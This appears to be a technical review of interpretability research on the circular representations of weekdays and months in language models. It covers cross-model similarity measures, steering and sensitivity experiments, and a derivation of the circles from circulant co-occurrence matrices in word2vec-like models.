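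David and Fomin's RSA scores against an ideal circle are less encouraging than the results on order, at 0.59 for Gemma and 0.77 for Qwen. The highest possible score is 0.94 instead of 1, because the ideal circle has tied distances and a real model generally doesn't. Both models score well below that, so some pairs of days are closer together than other pairs that are fewer steps apart. It isn't clear from the scores whether this happens with neighbouring days or only with pairs two and three steps apart.

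The two scores also barely limit how well Gemma and Qwen agree with each other, since the correlation between the two models could be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.97. If the circle were all they had in common, the correlation would be about 0.59 × 0.77 = 0.45. A correlation well above that would mean that the models depart from the circle in similar ways. David and Fomin have released their code and cached data, so somebody could probably calculate the actual correlation without running either model again.

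Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, come a little closer to comparing models. They left out each weekday in turn, fitted a probe made of sine waves to the embeddings of the other six, and used it to identify the missing day. In each of six models, the probe got 6 of the 7 days right, and 11 of the 12 months. The mistake was always the first item in the list, Monday or January. When the team reversed the lists, the mistake moved to Sunday and December, so the error probably comes from the probe.

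These results are evidence that the embeddings follow the calendar in all six models, although the team reports only its best runs. The identical scores don't show that the circles match, because each model had its own probe, which could adapt to that model's spacing, and because a probe that always fails on the first item can't score above 6 out of 7.

No published study appears to have aligned the weekday or month circles of different language models pair by pair. The nearest direct comparisons use numbers and ordinary words, which provide many more items to compare than weekdays do.

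### Numbers match across three families

Štefánik and colleagues used RSA to compare the input embeddings of number tokens between every pair of eight models from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi 4 families. The numbers from 0 to 999 form 499,500 pairs, so a few distances can't dominate the result. The team repeated the calculation with 1,000 random tokens that all the models share. For every pair of models, within and between families, RSA was higher for numbers than for random tokens. The Phi models agreed less well with the others.

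A high score for numbers still leaves some doubt about the details. If every model places 500 nearer to 501 than to 900, their distances will correlate even if they differ in finer ways, much as they do for weekdays in the right order. A second test addressed the finer structure. The team broke each model's number embeddings down into waves of different frequencies, ranked the frequencies by strength, and measured the overlap between two models' lists of the top *k*:

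overlap = (frequencies in both lists) / (frequencies in either list)

For *k* = 63, the overlap was 1 for every pair of models. A sequence of 1,000 numbers has about 500 frequencies, so two lists of 63 chosen at random would have an overlap of about 0.07.

Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 because it was the largest value that gave perfect agreement, so the exact number has no special meaning. That choice doesn't explain the agreement, because unrelated lists would be extremely unlikely to match perfectly at any sizeable *k*. But the test ignores the order of the frequencies within the list, so two models could use the same 63 in very different proportions and still match perfectly. This makes it a weaker check than comparing the strengths of the harmonics. It would be uninformative for weekdays, which have only three harmonics to choose from.

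### Ordinary words match too

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, covered more families. They compared 23 models from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemma and Pythia families, using about 300 words in fixed prompts such as "Thinking of the following concept", followed by the word. Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, it takes a table *K* of the inner products between all pairs of centred word vectors, then compares two models' tables:

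CKA = ⟨*K*_A, *K*_B⟩ / (‖*K*_A‖ ‖*K*_B‖)

The numerator of the similarity score multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Rotating or uniformly scaling a model's vectors doesn't change the score. Hu and colleagues used a version that corrects for small samples, and they compared layers at the same relative depth. Most pairs of models scored above 0.7 at nearly all depths, with a modest drop near the final layers.

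Hu and colleagues also tested whether context changes word vectors in similar ways across models. For each word, they measured how its vector changed when the prompt asked about, say, its sensory properties instead of just naming it. They found which words' vectors changed alike in Qwen2.5 7B, then used those similarities to predict the changes for unseen words in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. The predictions were better than chance in all three. Cyclic concepts might therefore match in how they respond to context as well as in their average positions, but Hu and colleagues didn't test calendar words separately.

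The language models matched one another better than they matched Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of word embeddings learned from co-occurrence statistics. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models share more than surface statistics. It is weak evidence against the text-statistics explanation in general, because Word2Vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, while the language models all processed the words in the same prompts. The older embeddings were also trained on different text, and much simpler models may miss patterns that every large model learns from the same sentences.

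Agreement can depend on which vectors one compares, even within a model family. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, correlated the similarities between 20,000 tokens across models of different sizes and found high correlations among GPT-2 models but low ones among Gemma 2 models. In the larger Llama 3 models, which use separate vectors for reading and predicting a token, only the vectors for prediction matched well. A low score between two weekday circles might therefore come from the choice of vectors, so one would need to repeat the comparison at several places in each model.

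### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. On this view, models would share the weekday circle because they all learn about the same world, in which weeks repeat. This is compatible with the text-statistics explanation, since text partly reflects that world.

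Gröger and colleagues argue that the usual measures exaggerate the convergence. One reason is that ordinary CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated data when the vectors have many dimensions and the sample is small. The score rises with the number of dimensions. Their experiments used up to eight times as many dimensions as samples, but seven weekday vectors with 4,096 dimensions have 585 times as many. Two unrelated sets of seven random vectors of that size would score over 0.99, because random vectors in so many dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart. RSA doesn't have this bias, since its average score is 0 when the labels are shuffled, but individual shuffles of only seven days can still score high.

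The second problem is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 comparisons, and the best of so many will look good by chance. There are only 360 possible orders of the weekdays around a circle, so searching through layers could easily turn up a false match.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the labels of one model many times and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

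(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if the original score is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models. Before the correction, CKA between the two kinds of model rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and for a Procrustes score it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. A measure of whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both models hardly changed, staying near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

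In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) agree about the distances but think the shared structure extends beyond nearest neighbours. For each model, they find the shortest network of links that connects all the items, then count how many links two models share. By this measure, too, vision and language models became more alike as they grew more capable.

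Both measures are easy to work out for the weekdays. If each day's two nearest neighbours are the days before and after it in both models, the models will agree perfectly on neighbours, compared with one third by chance. The shortest network linking all seven days will consist of every step around the circle except the longest. Two models will therefore share at least five of their six links, even if the longest step falls in a different place in each. So the kind of agreement that still holds despite the criticism is a shared cyclic order, which the weekday circles are already known to have.

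When You and colleagues also required the distances to match, the agreement became much weaker. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ),

where the D's are the link's length in each model after scaling, and τ here sets how strict the test is. At τ = 0.01, their middle setting, a 1% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.37. That is a demanding standard. On a flat circle, a gap of 44 degrees is 14% shorter than an even one, which would reduce its weight to almost nothing. Low scores on this test would rule out nearly exact agreement between two models, but not a useful resemblance.

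### A rotation that works for thousands of words

Comparisons between language and vision models may also understate how well two language models match. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether language models from five families match after a rotation. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. They compared these directions for 1,456 words in 23 models, using a corrected form of CKA. Models from different families scored an average of 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 after the words were shuffled. Agreement rose with model size up to about one billion parameters and then levelled off.

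Murphy and Brostow also removed the part of the similarities that they could predict from co-occurrence statistics and GloVe vectors, and the score fell only to 0.72. Simple co-occurrence statistics therefore don't explain most of the agreement between models on ordinary words, though richer patterns in text might. The result may not hold for weekdays and months, whose co-occurrence statistics are unusually regular.

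They then fitted a single rotation between two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, using a version of Procrustes alignment that also works when one model's vectors are longer than the other's. They used the rotation to map a word's direction from the first model to the second, pushed the second model's activations along it, and recorded the effect on about 2,500 other words. In late layers, these effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the effects of the second model's own direction for the word. An unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space, reached 0.78. The rotation achieved 92% of that correlation, and stretching individual axes accounted for most of the difference.

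Their vocabulary contained only lower-case words, which leaves out "Monday" and "January" as normally written, but the method would suit the weekdays well. A researcher could fit the rotation on thousands of words unrelated to the calendar, apply it to one model's seven weekday centroids, and measure how close each lands to the same day in the other model. Because the rotation wouldn't be fitted to the weekdays, it couldn't turn or flip the circle to make the wrong labels match, even if the seven points were equally spaced. The chance of getting every day right at random would therefore drop from 1 in 360 to 1 in 5,040.

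## Do positions between two weekdays mean anything to the model?

Separately trained models share the cyclic order of the weekdays, but that order covers only seven points. Researchers add the smooth curve that joins them in many plots. Positions along that curve may mean something to the model, so that a vector halfway between Monday and Tuesday represents "around midnight" or "one of the two". Or the model may have seven separate states that happen to lie around a circle, with no meaningful positions between them. Modell and colleagues argue that the shape should follow the concept, so a concept with seven values gives seven points and a continuous one gives an unbroken loop. Their theory allows either for weekdays, because there are seven day names but time itself is continuous.

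### The case for a continuous circle

Engels and colleagues found the weekdays clustered at the corners of a heptagon in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with nothing between neighbouring days. They then combined "very early" and "very late" with each day to make phrases that should fall in the gaps, and projected Mistral's layer 30 vectors for these phrases onto the plane of the unmodified weekdays. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" version lay closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

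With their sparse autoencoder, the same team also found that Mistral represents "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. They found no such intermediate words in GPT-2. A position between two days can therefore have a meaning, though "weekend" could be an eighth separate state.

Wurgaft and colleagues made the fullest case for continuity, using Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and took the layer 28 vector at the last token before the answer. They averaged these vectors by correct answer and fitted a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve, through the seven averages.

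They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities that Llama gave to the seven days and to everything else combined. They measured the distance between two such distributions, *p* and *q*, as

*d*(*p*, *q*) = ‖√*p* − √*q*‖ / √2,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The outputs formed a circle too. When the answer is Friday, most of the probability goes to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday, which brings neighbouring days closer together.

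Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for the weekdays and 0.89 for the months. Straight-line distances between the vectors matched the output curve less well, at 0.89 and 0.53. The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because if two closed curves pass through the days in calendar order with fairly even gaps, distances along them will correlate almost perfectly whatever the model does between the days. Wurgaft and colleagues included points between the days in the calculation, but took them from the fitted curves.

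Their steering experiment, in which the curved route took the probabilities through the days in order, does test positions between days. Over each route's 50 steps, the outputs strayed from the output curve by a total of 0.34 for the curved route and 0.93 for a straight line. They also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for vectors that would produce it. Those vectors followed the fitted curve fairly well, with an *R*² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. So at layer 28, a position between two neighbouring days predictably divides the probability between them.

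These results don't show that the model naturally produces vectors between the weekdays. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, describes seven clusters in a rough circle, in both the vectors and the outputs, with a path fitted through them.

### Steering at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of spline but steered much earlier in the network. They used ordinary sentences that mention a weekday, changed the vector at the weekday token in layer 2, and measured the effect at the final full stop.

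Suppose that the sentence names day *s*, whose centroid is **c**ₛ, and that σ(*u*) is the point at position *u* along the curve. They replaced the original vector **a** with

**x** = **a** + σ(*u*) − **c**ₛ.

This keeps whatever is specific to the sentence and changes only the day. When *u* is at Tuesday, the formula adds the difference between Tuesday's centroid and the original day's. Values of *u* between weekdays move the vector along the arc.

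Moving equal distances around the curve had very unequal effects. The output and the layer 28 vector barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days, so a full trip around the curve produced a staircase with seven steps. This contrast grew from layer to layer, which means it develops inside the network and not only when the last layer's vector is converted into word scores. Steering at layer 28 instead gave a much smoother response.

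### Seven minima in sensitivity

The staircase could depend on the direction of travel, so Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity in every direction at once. They used the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. If **x** is the vector at layer 2 and **y** is the resulting vector at layer 28, its entries are

*J*ᵢⱼ = ∂*y*ᵢ / ∂*x*ⱼ,

the rate at which the *i*-th number in **y** changes with the *j*-th number in **x**. The square root of the sum of all the squared entries is the Frobenius norm. A large norm means that small changes at layer 2 tend to have large effects at layer 28.

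The paper estimated this norm on a grid of 56 positions around the circle and 17 distances from the centre, out to 1.6 times the circle's radius. The map for Llama had seven minima, one at each day, and no eighth for the weekend. Each minimum extended inwards and outwards along a line from the centre, like a spoke of a wheel, which gave the paper its title.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found regions where small changes to a vector hardly affect the output, with high sensitivity at the borders. The argument that low sensitivity indicates separate states relies on this finding. If vectors from real text lie inside such regions, the model probably rarely reaches the sensitive arcs between weekdays.

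Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) complicate that inference in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They found that in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, sensitivity at a single point doesn't distinguish a vector produced by real text from an artificial vector with similar statistics. We already know that Monday's position is natural, but a low value there is poor evidence for it.

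The route between two vectors is more informative. Finlayson and colleagues found a barrier of high sensitivity between pairs of vectors from real text, while artificial pairs generally shared one low-sensitivity basin. Depending on the model, a random real pair had a higher barrier than a random artificial pair between 94% and nearly 100% of the time. The barriers between weekdays fit this pattern, which supports the idea of separate states. But Finlayson and colleagues picked their real vectors at random from web text and other documents, so such barriers are common and aren't specific to the calendar.

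Gupta and colleagues repeated the sensitivity test in three models. The table shows how many times more sensitive the later layer was to changes between the days than to those at the days.

| Direction of the change at layer 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the weekday vectors | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
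| All directions together (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

Llama and Mistral show the pattern in every direction, though the dips in overall sensitivity are shallow (12% in Llama). In GPT-2 XL, the pattern appears only along the circle and is much weaker. All three models represent the days in the same order, but the divisions between days are less sharp in GPT-2 XL.

GPT-2 XL is the oldest and smallest of the three, and Janiak and colleagues found that stable regions become better defined with more training and in larger models. That could explain the difference, though nobody has tested this for weekdays. The number of layers between steering and measurement can't explain it, because Gupta and colleagues found that the steps sharpen as that number increases, and GPT-2 XL had 40 such layers where the others had 26. GPT-2 XL's weak barriers also don't show that its circle is continuous.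 That would require evidence that the positions between weekdays carry information, which Gupta and colleagues looked for only in Llama.

### Time of day

If positions between two weekdays on the circle represent anything, the obvious candidate is time of day. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]", with 22 clock times and all seven days, and examined the vectors at the weekday token. The direction in which the vectors varied most tracked the hour, and the next two directions contained the weekday circle. The main axis for the hour was nearly perpendicular to the plane of the circle, at 88 degrees, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane.

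The small remainder showed the effect that Engels and colleagues reported. Early times moved a day's vector towards the previous day and late times moved it towards the next, by at most 6.3 degrees. If each day's share of the circle represented its 24 hours, 11 p.m. would be about 24 degrees from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size, so the shifts may not encode time.

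Even a small shift could matter if later layers used it, so the team gave Llama unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the predicted hour from its probabilities. Moving the weekday vector halfway to the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change along the difference between the "late" and "early" vectors, with the part along the circle removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore has usable information about time of day at the weekday token, but almost none of it is in the position around the circle.

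### Uncertainty between two days

A position halfway between two weekdays could also mean that the day is uncertain, as the divided probabilities in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment suggest. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", covering every pair of days and five levels of confidence. They read the layer 28 vector at the full stop of each sentence.

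On an ideal circle, the average of Monday and Wednesday points towards Tuesday at 0.62 of the radius, so an even blend of the two would look like a weak Tuesday. As the stated confidence became more balanced, Llama's vectors moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre but stayed about as close in angle to one of the two named days. When the sentence favoured the other day, most of them switched to that day's direction. Because some vectors were near one day and some near the other, an average over all the sentences could still have fallen between the two, so the team analysed the two clusters separately.

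Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. The pattern was clearest for weekdays two or three days apart. For neighbouring days, the two spokes were too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly. This is an important weakness because the question is about the arcs between neighbouring days.

### Nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text

The team also searched natural text for anything that might fill the gaps between weekdays. They collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday, used about a third to find the plane of the circle, and examined the other 32,799. Most of the scatter in these vectors was a shift that the preceding words cause in all seven days alike, and it made the vectors seem to cover the gaps.

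The team tested whether context moves a day around the circle by replacing the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six. The seven vectors for a given excerpt kept nearly the same arrangement and orientation, so the context had hardly moved any day around the circle. After removing the shift shared by each excerpt's seven vectors, the vectors from all the excerpts form seven clusters, one for each day. The midpoint between two neighbouring days is about 0.45 of the circle's radius from each, which is twice the typical scatter within a cluster, so few excerpts should produce a vector there.

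The sample limits what this test can find. Every excerpt ends in the name of a day, which excludes "weekend", the only word Engels and colleagues found between two days. The sample also covers only Llama, whereas they found "weekend" in Mistral.

### Do seven words force seven states?

The staircase could come from the vocabulary. A model has to produce "Monday" or "Tuesday" and has no word for a point between them, so its later layers may turn any intermediate position into one day or the other. This is likely with the arithmetic questions, where the weekday names receive 74% of the probability for the next token. Gupta and colleagues therefore used ordinary sentences for their main tests, where the weekday names receive only 2% at the point of measurement.

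Even at 2%, the scores for the weekday names changed greatly during steering. The team set the scores of all 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) to minus infinity and recalculated the probabilities. This made the effect much smaller, but its seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same seven peaks.

The scores of individual tokens are also evidence against the objection. Each weekday's score changed most near its own day, once per trip around the circle. The tokens with the clearest sevenfold rhythm were unrelated to weekdays, and the vectors the model uses to score them were no more similar to the weekday vectors than a random token's would be. Weekday outputs evidently amplify the staircase but don't fully explain it.

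These controls address the model's output words, but its input words are just as discrete. Llama has one starting vector for "Monday" and another for "Tuesday", and no text produces a starting vector halfway between them. By layer 2, the model has done little to blur this distinction, so the seven states may reflect only the seven input words. That would explain why the states are separate, but the arcs between them would still have no meaning. Gupta and colleagues expect weekdays to be an especially favourable case for finding discreteness, and they suggest testing colour next.

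### How both sets of results can be right

The two teams steered different vectors. In an arithmetic question, the weekday token carries the day named in the question, and the last token eventually carries the answer. Gupta and colleagues could identify the day at the weekday token every time from layer 2 onwards. At the last token, they succeeded 12% of the time in layer 2, slightly worse than guessing, and didn't exceed 80% until layer 18. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the shape.

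Gupta and colleagues reproduced both results with the arithmetic questions. Steering at the weekday token in layer 2 produced a stepwise change, with sensitivity along the circle 3.56 times as high between the days as at the days themselves. Steering at the last token in layer 28 produced a smooth change. The wording of the prompt therefore matters much less than where the experimenter intervenes.

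Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a vector at layer 28 has little processing left before it becomes word scores. Moving it gradually from one answer to another should change the probabilities gradually, and this would probably also work for two unrelated answers. The days appear in order along the curved route because the curve passes through their centroids in that order. Steering smoothly between answers at a late layer is useful for controlling a model's output, but it is weak evidence that the model represents the week as continuous.

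When comparing models, it is safer to treat the weekday circle as seven points. The fitted curve is determined by the seven centroids, so comparing two models' arcs adds nothing to comparing their centroids. Seven separate points don't favour either explanation of why models share the circle, because co-occurrence statistics for the names of the days concern seven words, and calendar arithmetic in whole days moves between seven positions.

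The weekdays could still lie on a continuous circle. The spline is only one way to join them, and a curve that bends into dimensions the sensitivity map didn't cover might avoid the barriers. It is also unknown whether barriers appear between close values of a continuous concept, such as two similar shades of blue. If they do, the barriers between weekdays don't rule out continuity.

The late layers also need closer study. Gupta and colleagues tested uncertainty at the end of a statement, where the model did not have to name a day. When Llama answers an arithmetic question and divides its probability between Friday and Saturday, its vector at the last token might well lie between the vectors for those two days. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged their vectors by correct answer, which would hide such cases. Plotting a separate vector for each of the 49 questions, with the probabilities Llama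 gave to each day, would show whether any lie between two weekdays.

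## How can word counts alone produce a circle?

Karkada and colleagues proved that translation symmetry in word counts is enough to produce a circle, and the text-statistics explanation for word embeddings rests on this proof. The proof involves no calendar arithmetic. It also gives the size of each harmonic, so it predicts how far the loop bends out of its plane as well as the order of the days.

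### From counts to a matrix

Karkada and colleagues counted how often words appear near each other in English Wikipedia. For every word, they counted the 16 words on either side, giving the adjacent word a weight of 16, the next a weight of 15, and so on down to 1. The co-occurrence probability P(i, j) is the total weight for words i and j divided by the total for all pairs. Summing P(i, j) over every j gives P(i), the probability of word i on its own.

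Common words often appear together just because they are common. If words fell in random order, the pair would have the probability P(i)P(j), so the useful quantity is the ratio

R(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)).

The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), a long-established measure of association between words. Karkada and colleagues use a close relative, the normalized co-occurrence matrix M⋆. It has one row and one column for every word in the vocabulary, and its entries are

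M⋆(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))) = 2(R − 1) / (R + 1).

Both measures are 0 for words that appear together exactly as often as expected by chance. If they appear together twice as often, M⋆ is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69. The gap grows for stronger associations, and at ten times chance the values are 1.64 and 2.30. Storan and colleagues give the relation M⋆ = 2 tanh(PMI/2), so both measures rank pairs of words in the same order. The main practical difference is that M⋆ stays between −2 and 2, while PMI is minus infinity for two words that never appear together.

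### What word2vec learns from the matrix

Word2vec, a popular method from 2013, adjusts its word vectors so that the dot product of two words is high if they appear near each other and low if they are paired at random. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that with enough dimensions, the best dot product for each pair is its PMI minus a constant. But real embeddings have a few hundred dimensions for many thousands of words, so they can only approximate the PMI table. The result doesn't determine which approximation word2vec finds.

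Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a slightly simplified word2vec. They replaced its training loss with an approximation that is accurate for small dot products. Leaving aside the weights that word2vec gives to different pairs, a pair with dot product x, observed probability a = P(i, j) and chance probability b = P(i)P(j) contributes

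a(x²/4 − x) + b(x²/4 + x).

Completing the square turns this into

((a + b)/4) × (x − (a − b)/(½(a + b)))² + a constant.

The fraction inside the bracket is M⋆(i, j), so the loss is lowest when the dot product equals that entry. Karkada and colleagues chose weights that make every pair count equally, so training minimizes the total squared error between the vectors' dot products and the entries of M⋆.

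That problem has a known solution in terms of eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that comes out of multiplication by the matrix unchanged except for a scaling factor, its eigenvalue. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the eigenvectors of M⋆, in order of their eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the best vector for word i in d dimensions is

**w**(i) = (√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …, √λ_d φ_d(i)).

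Rotating or reflecting all the vectors together does not change their dot products, so the solution is unique only up to rotation and reflection. Training from small random vectors finds the directions one at a time, starting with the one with the largest eigenvalue.

The simplification lowers accuracy only slightly. On a standard test of analogies, word2vec got 68.0% right, the simplified version 65.1%, and vectors calculated directly from M⋆ 66.3%. Vectors calculated from PMI in the same way got only 8.4%, because pairs of words that hardly ever appear together have the most influence on the fit. *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) had already used a similar expansion for small vectors to argue that word2vec amounts to finding leading eigenvectors.

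These eigenvectors cover the whole vocabulary, which was 25,000 words in the Wikipedia experiments. But if the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce M⋆ exactly, the dot products among the seven weekday vectors form the seven-by-seven block of M⋆ for those words. Running PCA on the seven vectors then gives the eigenvectors of that block with its mean removed, and the other words don't affect the result.

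### Translation symmetry makes the matrix circulant

Karkada and colleagues assume that the entry for two members of a cyclic concept depends only on the distance between them, measured in the shorter direction:

M⋆(i, j) = C(distance from i to j).

This property is called translation symmetry, and the function C is called the kernel. The entry for January and February should equal the entry for November and December, even if some of these months are much more common than others, because each word's frequency has already been divided out in M⋆.

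Karkada and colleagues also suggest why text would have this property. Suppose that each word i has a time of year tᵢ when writers use it most, and that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is a bump with the same shape for every word. "Ski" would peak in winter and "beach" in summer. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

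where K measures how much two bumps overlap. Only the time between the peaks is left in the formula. The same reasoning would work for a week if the names of the days had equally spaced bumps of the same shape.

In an invented example of the matrix, C is 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbouring days, 0.4 for days two apart and 0.3 for days three apart. These values mean that neighbouring days appear together 1.86 times as often as expected by chance (R = 1.86), and days three apart 1.35 times as often (R = 1.35).

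| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Tue | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Wed | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Thu | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fri | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Sat | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sun | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

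Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant.

### Why sines and cosines appear

Every circulant matrix of this kind has the same eigenvectors, whatever numbers it contains. To see why, take the list of cosines cos(θd) for the days d = 0 to 6, where θ = 2πk/7 and k is a whole number, and multiply it by the matrix. The result for day d is a weighted sum over all the days, in which the day a steps later and the day a steps earlier have the same weight C(a). Their cosines combine neatly:

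cos(θ(d + a)) + cos(θ(d − a)) = 2 cos(θa) cos(θd).

Every term therefore contains the factor cos(θd), and the whole sum is

(C(0) + 2C(1) cos θ + 2C(2) cos 2θ + 2C(3) cos 3θ) × cos(θd).

The result is the original cosines multiplied by the number in the first bracket, which is the eigenvalue λₖ. The same calculation with sines gives the same eigenvalue. PCA therefore assigns the sine and cosine equal variance, which places the days on a circle. If the two eigenvalues differed, the days would lie on an ellipse.

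For k = 0 the cosines are all 1. This eigenvector only shifts all seven days together, and Storan and colleagues prove that subtracting the mean removes it and leaves the others exactly as they were. The remaining eigenvectors form three pairs, one for each harmonic. For a cyclic concept with n members, the vector for member d is

**w**(d) = √(2/n) × (√λ₁ cos(2πd/n), √λ₁ sin(2πd/n), √λ₂ cos(4πd/n), √λ₂ sin(4πd/n), …).

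The first two coordinates trace a circle. The next two go around twice as fast, so plotting either one as height above that circle makes the loop rise and fall twice, like the edge of a saddle.

### The sums for seven days

With the invented values, the four eigenvalues are:

λ₀ = 1 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 3.60

λ₁ = 1 + 1.2(0.623) + 0.8(−0.223) + 0.6(−0.901) = 1.03

λ₂ = 1 + 1.2(−0.223) + 0.8(−0.901) + 0.6(0.623) = 0.39

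λ₃ = 1 + 1.2(−0.901) + 0.8(0.623) + 0.6(−0.223) = 0.28

Removing the mean drops λ₀. Each of the others counts twice, once for the sine and once for the cosine, so the total variance is 2(1.03 + 0.39 + 0.28) = 3.40. The plain circle holds 2.06 of this, or 61%. The effective dimension, which would be 2 for a flat circle, is

3.40² / (2(1.03² + 0.39² + 0.28²)) = 11.56 / 2.58 = 4.5.

A plot of the first two components would show a perfect heptagon in calendar order, but it would leave out nearly two fifths of the variation. In the full space, neighbouring days are 0.89 apart, days two steps apart are 1.10 apart, and days three steps apart are 1.18 apart. The longest of these distances is only 1.32 times the shortest, whereas on a flat circle it would be 2.25 times the shortest.

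The effective dimensions David and Fomin report for Gemma and Qwen, 4.8 and 5.0, are close to the 4.5 in this example. Word counts could therefore be expected to produce a loop that is far from flat. The similarity isn't strong evidence for word counts as the cause, because random scatter in the centroids would also raise the effective dimension.

### Why the slowest harmonic is the largest

The sums for λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ contain the same three cosines, 0.623, −0.223 and −0.901, in different orders. In λ₁ the largest cosine multiplies the value for neighbouring days and the smallest multiplies the value for days three apart. This order gives the largest total if the association falls with distance. So for seven days, any kernel that falls steadily makes the plain circle the largest harmonic, and the exact values determine only how much larger it is than the others.

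If days two apart, rather than adjacent days, had the strongest association, the third harmonic could be the strongest and place Monday between Wednesday and Saturday. Bach's chords follow the circle of fifths for the same reason, because chords a fifth apart have the strongest association.

Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential kernel describes the counts for months well. In this kernel, the association shrinks by a constant factor q with each step. Because the concept is cyclic, the kernel adds up every route between two members: forwards, backwards, and around the whole cycle again. April and January are three months apart in one direction and nine in the other, and a mention of both could refer to either interval. Apart from a constant that is the same for every harmonic, the sum gives

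λₖ = (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(2πk/n) + q²).

As k rises from 1 to n/2, the cosine falls, the denominator grows and λₖ shrinks. If the cycle has very many members, such as the 365 dates of the year, the formula approaches

λₖ = 2σ / (1 + π²σ²k²),

where σ is the distance over which the association falls to about 37% of its starting value, in units of half a cycle. The radius of each harmonic is proportional to √λₖ. If the association fades slowly, the radii are roughly in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

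For the seven weekdays, the formula with q gives these shares of the variance:

| Factor per day (q) | First harmonic | Second harmonic | Third harmonic | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 49% | 29% | 22% | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 25% | 17% | 4.7 |
| 0.8 | 65% | 21% | 14% | 4.1 |
| Close to 1 | 66% | 20% | 13% | 4.0 |

An exponential kernel can never give the plain circle more than about two thirds of the variance, however slowly the association fades.

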